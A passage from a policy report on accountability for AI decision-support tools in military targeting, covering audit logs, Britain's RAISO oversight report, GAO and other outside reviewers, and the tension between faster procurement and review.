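The trace so far covers one tool, but a headquarters may use AI at several earlier points. One program might have chosen which drone video to show the analyst, another translated an intercepted phone call, and a third summarised the week's reports about the road. According to the Ministry of Defence minutes, this kind of influence on later targeting decisions is potentially "invisible" but significant.

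Five programs that each give a correct result 98% of the time might each deserve a low risk rating, but if their errors are independent, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is wrong. An investigator who checks only the vehicle detector could miss a mistranslation that persuaded the targeting staff to believe the detector's result.

Five separate logs would solve this only if someone could connect them. The headquarters could give each possible target a number when it first appears, and attach that number to every AI output that contributes to the file. The British labelling rule for documents and images made with AI would help if staff kept the label when copying a paragraph into another report.

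*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) states that users of systems with several layers need to understand each layer and how the layers work together, which it considers very difficult. Its account of traceability covers developers as well as operators, along with monitoring, auditing and logging.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a workflow that would make the connections easier to record. All data enters with a tag showing its origin. The models produce structured outputs that cannot act as commands, and a state-controlled layer checks each output against limits on its use. People then review it at set points, and only an authorised person can turn it into an operational decision. Logs cover the whole process. The paper reports no trial of the workflow, so it does not establish how well it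 would work in a busy headquarters.

Assaad and Hepworth propose keeping records, logs and key decisions at every stage of an AI command system's life, and documenting who is responsible for each activity. In their example, the system takes no further action if the commander makes no decision. A good log would also record when this happens. If a commander let ten flags lapse and approved the eleventh, comparing them might show what the commander was looking for.

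### Objections to more record-keeping

Commanders could reasonably object that paperwork takes time during a battle. If an analyst had to spend 30 seconds explaining each of 400 flags a day, the explanations would take more than three hours, leaving less time for the checking that the records are meant to encourage.

Software can record most of the information automatically, including the model version, the image, the times and the final choice. The headquarters could ask for a written reason only when an analyst accepts a flag that the second source does not clearly support. Writing 15 of these a day would take less than eight minutes in total. At ten megabytes of images per flag, 400 flags a day need only four gigabytes of storage, and the headquarters can keep them on a local disk if the enemy jams its network. Persi Paoli and Afina point out that pilots and cyber operators already keep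 detailed logs.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. An enemy who obtained a log of what a detector missed would learn how to hide from it, and a log that combined targets, sensors and times could be more sensitive than any single entry. The UK Ministry of Defence recognises a similar problem with models, which must be classified at least as highly as the data used to build them and may need a higher classification because they combine that data. Suppliers may also want to protect their designs.

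Secrecy justifies restricting who reads a log, but investigators with the right clearance can still use it. A headquarters can also record a model's inputs and outputs without revealing how the supplier built it. The ministry wants evidence of ethical use to be as open as security allows, so it could publish a summary with the locations and sensors removed. The public may still learn nothing, because a government can hold the evidence and not release its conclusions, as with the unpublished American inquiry into the Minab strike.

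Record-keeping can also become an empty routine. An analyst who has to tick "second source checked" 400 times a day will soon tick it automatically, and the file will contain 400 false assurances. Whittaker reports that the British handbook warns against treating assurance as a one-off "tick-box" exercise, but that warning will do little to change how analysts work on a night shift.

If an analyst ticks the box without opening the second source, automatic logs can at least show this to the headquarters within a day. Supervisors could also review a random sample of flags in detail. People can still leave a window open without looking at it, so the logs are better at detecting skipped checks than poor ones.

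More detailed records may also make blame less fair. A tool can easily measure that an analyst took 11 seconds, but it does not automatically record the meeting at which someone cut the shift from three analysts to one, or the phone call in which a project manager decided that version 2 needed no new assessment. If a ministry logs every click by junior staff but does not record senior decisions, most of the evidence its investigators find will be against the most junior person involved. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recommends recording who changed a system's configuration, on which model version and with whose approval. A military log should cover staffing and time limits in the same way, and name the officer who set them.

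## Who checks the owners

A log naming the officer who cut a night shift is useful only if somebody can ask that officer why. Analysts answer to supervisors and commanders to higher headquarters, but few people can question a general who is accountable for AI across a whole organisation. Of the three countries, only Britain appears to have published an account of how its senior AI officers are doing, and that account relied on the organisations' own statements. Advisers, legislators and auditors have also examined military AI, mostly less directly.

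### The first report on the RAISOs

The Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork* in October 2025, less than a year after its directive created the RAISO role. The report summarises the organisations' yearly assurance statements and lists 17 organisations with a RAISO. It assesses their progress in governing AI but not the wider effects of using it. Overall, the ministry judged that the work is "at a formative stage" and that the best early results were in organisations that combine strong leadership with technical skill.

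Every statement mentioned the shortage of qualified and experienced staff, which the ministry calls the most significant challenge. The ministry needs to recruit outside experts, train some of its own people to a high level and teach everyone else the basics. It also admits that it must get better at identifying which suppliers have responsible practices. This is a serious weakness because a RAISO whose staff cannot judge a supplier's evidence has to rely on the supplier's claims.

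Over half of the 17 organisations, which could mean as few as nine, had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The figure counts the Army and a small regulator equally. A minority of organisations were not yet using AI. One of the smaller bodies, the Single Source Regulations Office, oversees the pricing of defence contracts awarded without competition. It describes its RAISO as a source of expert guidance, while a working group monitors the use of AI and reviews the risks. This may suit an office whose staff use AI to write documents, but it reveals little about how the role works in an organisation that uses AI to find targets.

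Support for the RAISOs was often improvised. In some organisations, technical experts helped them alongside their main jobs, which worked well for selected projects. The statements suggested that dedicated teams would be useful, especially in larger organisations with many AI projects.

The organisations also said they urgently need more consistent contract terms. The ministry expects duplicated work and frustrated suppliers without them. It encourages RAISOs to develop suitable terms with their commercial teams, and plans forums where they can share what they learn. But if the Army and Navy each write their own clauses before comparing them, they may reproduce the inconsistency they complained about.

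These admissions are fairly credible, since organisations have little reason to exaggerate their own shortages. The favourable conclusions need more support. The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, and that local management of ethical risk is appropriate to the risks. It has not published the statements behind these judgements, or said how many systems are at each risk level, how many went to more senior officials or how many it halted.

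Even a count of halted systems would be hard to interpret on its own. A count of zero could mean that all the Army's systems were safe or that nobody was looking for problems. The count would be more informative alongside the number of incidents reported and systems inspected.

An inspector could check the statements with little effort by examining a sample of files. Suppose the Army declares that all 200 of its AI projects have adequate evidence, but 30 of them do not. An inspector who picked 20 projects at random would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 30. The inspector would have to be able to recognise inadequate evidence, and staff with that skill are in short supply, but 20 files are a manageable number.

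The ministry ends by promising to prioritise and implement the report's recommendations, but the report does not list them, so outsiders cannot check whether the ministry has kept this promise. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December, although the organisations must produce statements every year. A second edition could show whether the shortages have eased.

### The powers of outside bodies

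| Body | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Ethics Advisory Panel | What the ministry chooses to show it | Nothing |
| British parliamentary committees | Public evidence, and secret material if the ministry agrees | Witnesses and papers in principle, but not ministers; the government replies by convention |
| Australian parliamentary committees | Public evidence, including officials' answers about spending | Witnesses and documents in principle, although ministers often resist on public-interest grounds |
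| Australia's Auditor-General | Defence documents and premises | Documents and answers, but no change of policy |
| Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force | Military conduct, including on operations | Answers from serving personnel |
| US Government Accountability Office | Most Pentagon records | Records, through the courts if necessary, but no change of policy |
| Pentagon inspector general | Most Pentagon records, unless the Secretary blocks an inquiry on national security grounds | Documents, by subpoena |
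| US Congress | Classified reports and briefings as well as public evidence | Testimony and documents; it can also change the law and the budget |

None of these bodies has the routine job of checking whether a named owner was right to accept a particular system's risks, though some could choose to do so.

### Britain's ethics panel

The Ministry of Defence set up the AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to advise on and challenge its AI policy. The panel helped develop the ministry's ethical principles, and it reviews draft policies and real cases. Its members include critics of the ministry's approach. An engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and the head of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, both attended the meeting on 3 December 2025, according to the ministry's minutes.

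This was the panel's eleventh meeting and its first since February. The ministry's chief scientific adviser chaired it as a stand-in because Defence Reform had not settled who would be the permanent chair. Members asked to meet more often, and officials agreed to draw up a schedule. No later meeting appears in the public record.

At the 90-minute December meeting, members discussed the reorganisation, a new policy on responsible AI, and decision-support systems in targeting. A panel that meets so briefly and rarely can improve a draft policy but cannot inspect the systems of 17 organisations.

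Its discussions can still identify problems that a RAISO might miss. Members warned that AI may give people fewer chances to influence a system's output, and wanted the ministry to create ways for people to disagree with the system. During the discussion of targeting, someone warned that human oversight may gradually become secondary to technical requirements if armed forces carry out more of their legal and ethical checks through systems designed around machines. An owner who checked each new tool separately could easily overlook this change.

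The panel does more than restrain the use of AI. Its members also wanted the ministry to pay more attention to the ethical risks of *not* using it, and to present ethics as clear boundaries that help people decide faster. The ministry can choose which advice to accept.

### Parliament and the government's replies

A special House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 examining AI in weapons. *Proceed with Caution*, its report, called for an official definition of autonomous weapons and for the ethics panel to review how the armed forces apply ethical principles in practice. The UK government replied in 2024 in *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. It declined to adopt a definition, though much of the debate about banning such weapons depends on one. The committee had been appointed for a single inquiry and had closed by then, so it could not question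 ministers about their reply.

The House of Commons Defence Committee is permanent and can return to a subject. Its remit covers the ministry's spending, administration and policy. In January 2025, its report *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* criticised the ministry for too often treating AI as a novelty. Nine months later, the ministry stated in its report on the RAISOs that it could no longer treat AI as experimental.

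The committee was mainly pressing the ministry to adopt AI more effectively. Witnesses from Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told it that AI firms measure product timelines in weeks or months. Their evidence was relevant to an inquiry into capacity, but companies that sell AI to armed forces also have an interest in faster buying. The committee has since heard evidence on the Digital Targeting Web, so it has reason to examine safeguards more closely. It could start by asking for the organisations' unpublished statements, in confidence if necessary.

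Journalists and members of the public can also check the owners through Freedom of Information requests, such as the request about AI in policy documents that Thomas reported. Exemptions for defence and security make these requests much less useful for targeting systems.

### Australia's auditors and inspectors

Australia's rules for Accountable Officers were only nine months old in December 2026, and no outside body appears to have published a review of how they work.

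Parliament's interest in the subject is much older. In 2015 a Senate committee studying uncrewed military vehicles recommended that the Australian Defence Force review whether its policies on autonomous weapons were adequate. Senators can also question defence officials in public at the regular hearings on government spending. They could ask how many Accountable Officers there are and how many handovers have a complete record. Both figures would be useful, and providing them should not require disclosing secret information.

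The Auditor-General could go further by reading the handover files. A 2025 audit of the civilian tax office found that the office had not completed data-ethics assessments for about three-quarters of the AI models it was using. There appears to be no equivalent audit of military AI. Such an audit would be harder to publish because the Attorney-General can keep sensitive material out of a public audit report. In 2018, the Attorney-General did this with parts of an audit of the Army's Hawkei vehicles.

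The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF) is the most likely of these bodies to investigate a strike. The office has no known public finding on AI, but it has investigated Australian special forces in Afghanistan. In 2020, after four years, that inquiry reported credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people. It concluded that more senior commanders bore "moral command responsibility" even where they were not personally at fault, and in 2024 the government stripped some of them of medals. A similar approach to AI could impose consequences on an owner who had broken no criminal law, but it would come years too late to prevent the next mistake.

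A separate inspector-general oversees the intelligence agencies. They include the Australian Signals Directorate, which the defence settings on AI do not cover.

### American auditors

The most detailed outside review is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 14 October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. It examined how the Pentagon was putting its responsible AI principles into practice. A Senate committee requested the review in 2024.

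According to GAO, the CDAO issues guidance and organisations such as the Army carry it out. Each of these organisations had to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead, and officials told GAO that this was one of the first tasks they completed. The leads resemble British RAISOs more than the approvers of autonomous weapons do, but their stated job is to support the department's implementation plan. GAO also confirmed that in August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO's office under the research under secretary, as the later AI strategy had suggested.

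The Responsible AI Working Council, where parts of the department coordinate, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four organisations told GAO that working together would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out how others governed AI while it was building its own system. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter defining its duties or how often it must meet.

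The office that runs the programme was also short of staff. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the current restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still unfinished.

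GAO also surveyed ten military organisations about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

- Nine organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.
- Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
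- Four reported that no requirements for their system matched the department's principles for carrying out responsible AI.

An organisation can therefore have an oversight body even though its project teams have not identified the risks it should oversee. The survey cannot show how common this is. Even if GAO had chosen the ten uses at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials believed the real total was higher.

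Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps reported that the department's tools for responsible AI were unavailable on classified systems, where much targeting work takes place. An Air Force respondent complained of having too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. An owner in either position could follow the guidance and still be unable to check a targeting system.

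GAO made two recommendations, on a charter for the council and on the office's staffing. The department agreed with both, but GAO cannot force it to follow them. In an earlier review, GAO had urged the department to align its staffing plans with its AI strategy. GAO's recommendations on the AI workforce and on collaboration were still open in May 2026, and GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

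### The inspector general and Congress

The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but reports to Congress as well as the Secretary. In 2020 the office found that several military organisations and contractors had not consistently protected the data behind their AI projects. This matters for targeting because someone who can alter a detector's training data may be able to make it miss real launchers. The office's independence has limits, as President Trump showed in January 2025 when he dismissed the inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general across the government.

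Congress has the strongest powers of these bodies because it can rewrite the rules and withhold money. It has already required yearly reports on the approval of lethal autonomous weapons. Those reports do not necessarily cover software that only recommends targets, so legislators may know more about a drone that goes through senior review than about the program that recommends most of a headquarters' targets.

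Using these powers takes political will. Lawmakers have already demanded the military's findings on the Minab school strike, and Congress could subpoena them. But the majority party usually decides whether to issue a subpoena, and it may not want to embarrass a president from the same party.

Public hearings can at least draw attention to a problem. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers one held in Washington in September. Neither a charter for the working council nor seven more staff would directly address the critics' concern about the pace of targeting.

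### Faster buying and slower checks

The British and American defence ministries both want to adopt AI faster, as the Ministry of Defence's June 2026 letter to staff and Hegseth's AI strategy make clear. Critics worry that the haste will weaken review. The Ministry of Defence argues that good governance speeds up adoption, because clear rules give project teams confidence and let suppliers know what to provide. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI similarly claimed that trust in AI would overcome hesitation about using it.

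In their February 2026 study for SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin conclude that procurement reforms are neither inherently aligned with responsible AI nor opposed to it. The slow, formal stages of traditional procurement also serve as points of oversight, so removing one may remove a check. But a ministry that publishes its standards for error rates, testing and documentation in advance can save suppliers from redesigning a product later and avoid repeated requests for missing paperwork.

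Britain's 2024 procurement model sets a maximum of three years for digital programmes and five for equipment. Teams deliver a basic version quickly and improve it in service. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the model does not explain how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI fit into this schedule, although it provides for experts to challenge a programme's assumptions at the start. CSIS also cautions that faster procurement does not necessarily address what is different about AI.

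Frequent updates can help or harm accountability. If someone has to approve each version, the ministry gets many chances to catch a fault. But suppose the vehicle-flagging tool gets a new version every month and an ethical risk assessment takes six weeks. Version 3 would enter service before the assessors had finished with version 2. The Army would have to slow the releases, speed up the assessments or decide which changes could go ahead without an assessment. An owner should make that choice openly.

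Ukraine has made buying much faster through Brave1, a state-run programme whose online market lets military units choose from over 1,000 products. Each product reportedly has to pass a legal and ethical review, but few details of the process are public. Reviewing each product once, before it is listed, saves brigades from repeating the work, but it cannot account for how each brigade will use the product, which was the difficulty in the coastal-road case. Because Ukraine is under invasion, waiting for a better review would also lead to more deaths.

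Shared testing is probably the best argument for the British ministry's position. In November 2025 the ministry launched a pilot, the AI Model Arena, which tests different companies' models against the same standards for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A RAISO with few technical staff could use the results instead of commissioning a new test for every product. This could make buying quicker and more careful, as long as somebody still tests the chosen model in the conditions where troops will use it.

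In the United States, the working council stopped meeting in late 2024, more than a year before Hegseth's AI strategy, and resumed while he was in office. The drive for speed therefore does not by itself explain the lapse in oversight. Officials blamed competing work on other safeguards, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risk.

Staff shortages may therefore be a more immediate threat to review than fast buying, although fast buying makes the shortages worse. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office has filled three of its ten posts, which leaves 126 reported uses of AI for each member of staff. Filling all ten would reduce that to about 38. The office has to provide guidance and tools for every use, though it does not review each one itself, and the number of uses is likely to grow.

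The Ministry of Defence has not published evidence that would test its claim about speed. It could compare how long similar projects took to get approval before and after the 2024 directive, and how many serious faults emerged in their first year of service. The ministry would have a good case if approvals became faster and faults did not increase. But faster approvals would be a warning if they happened because teams rated more of their projects as low risk.
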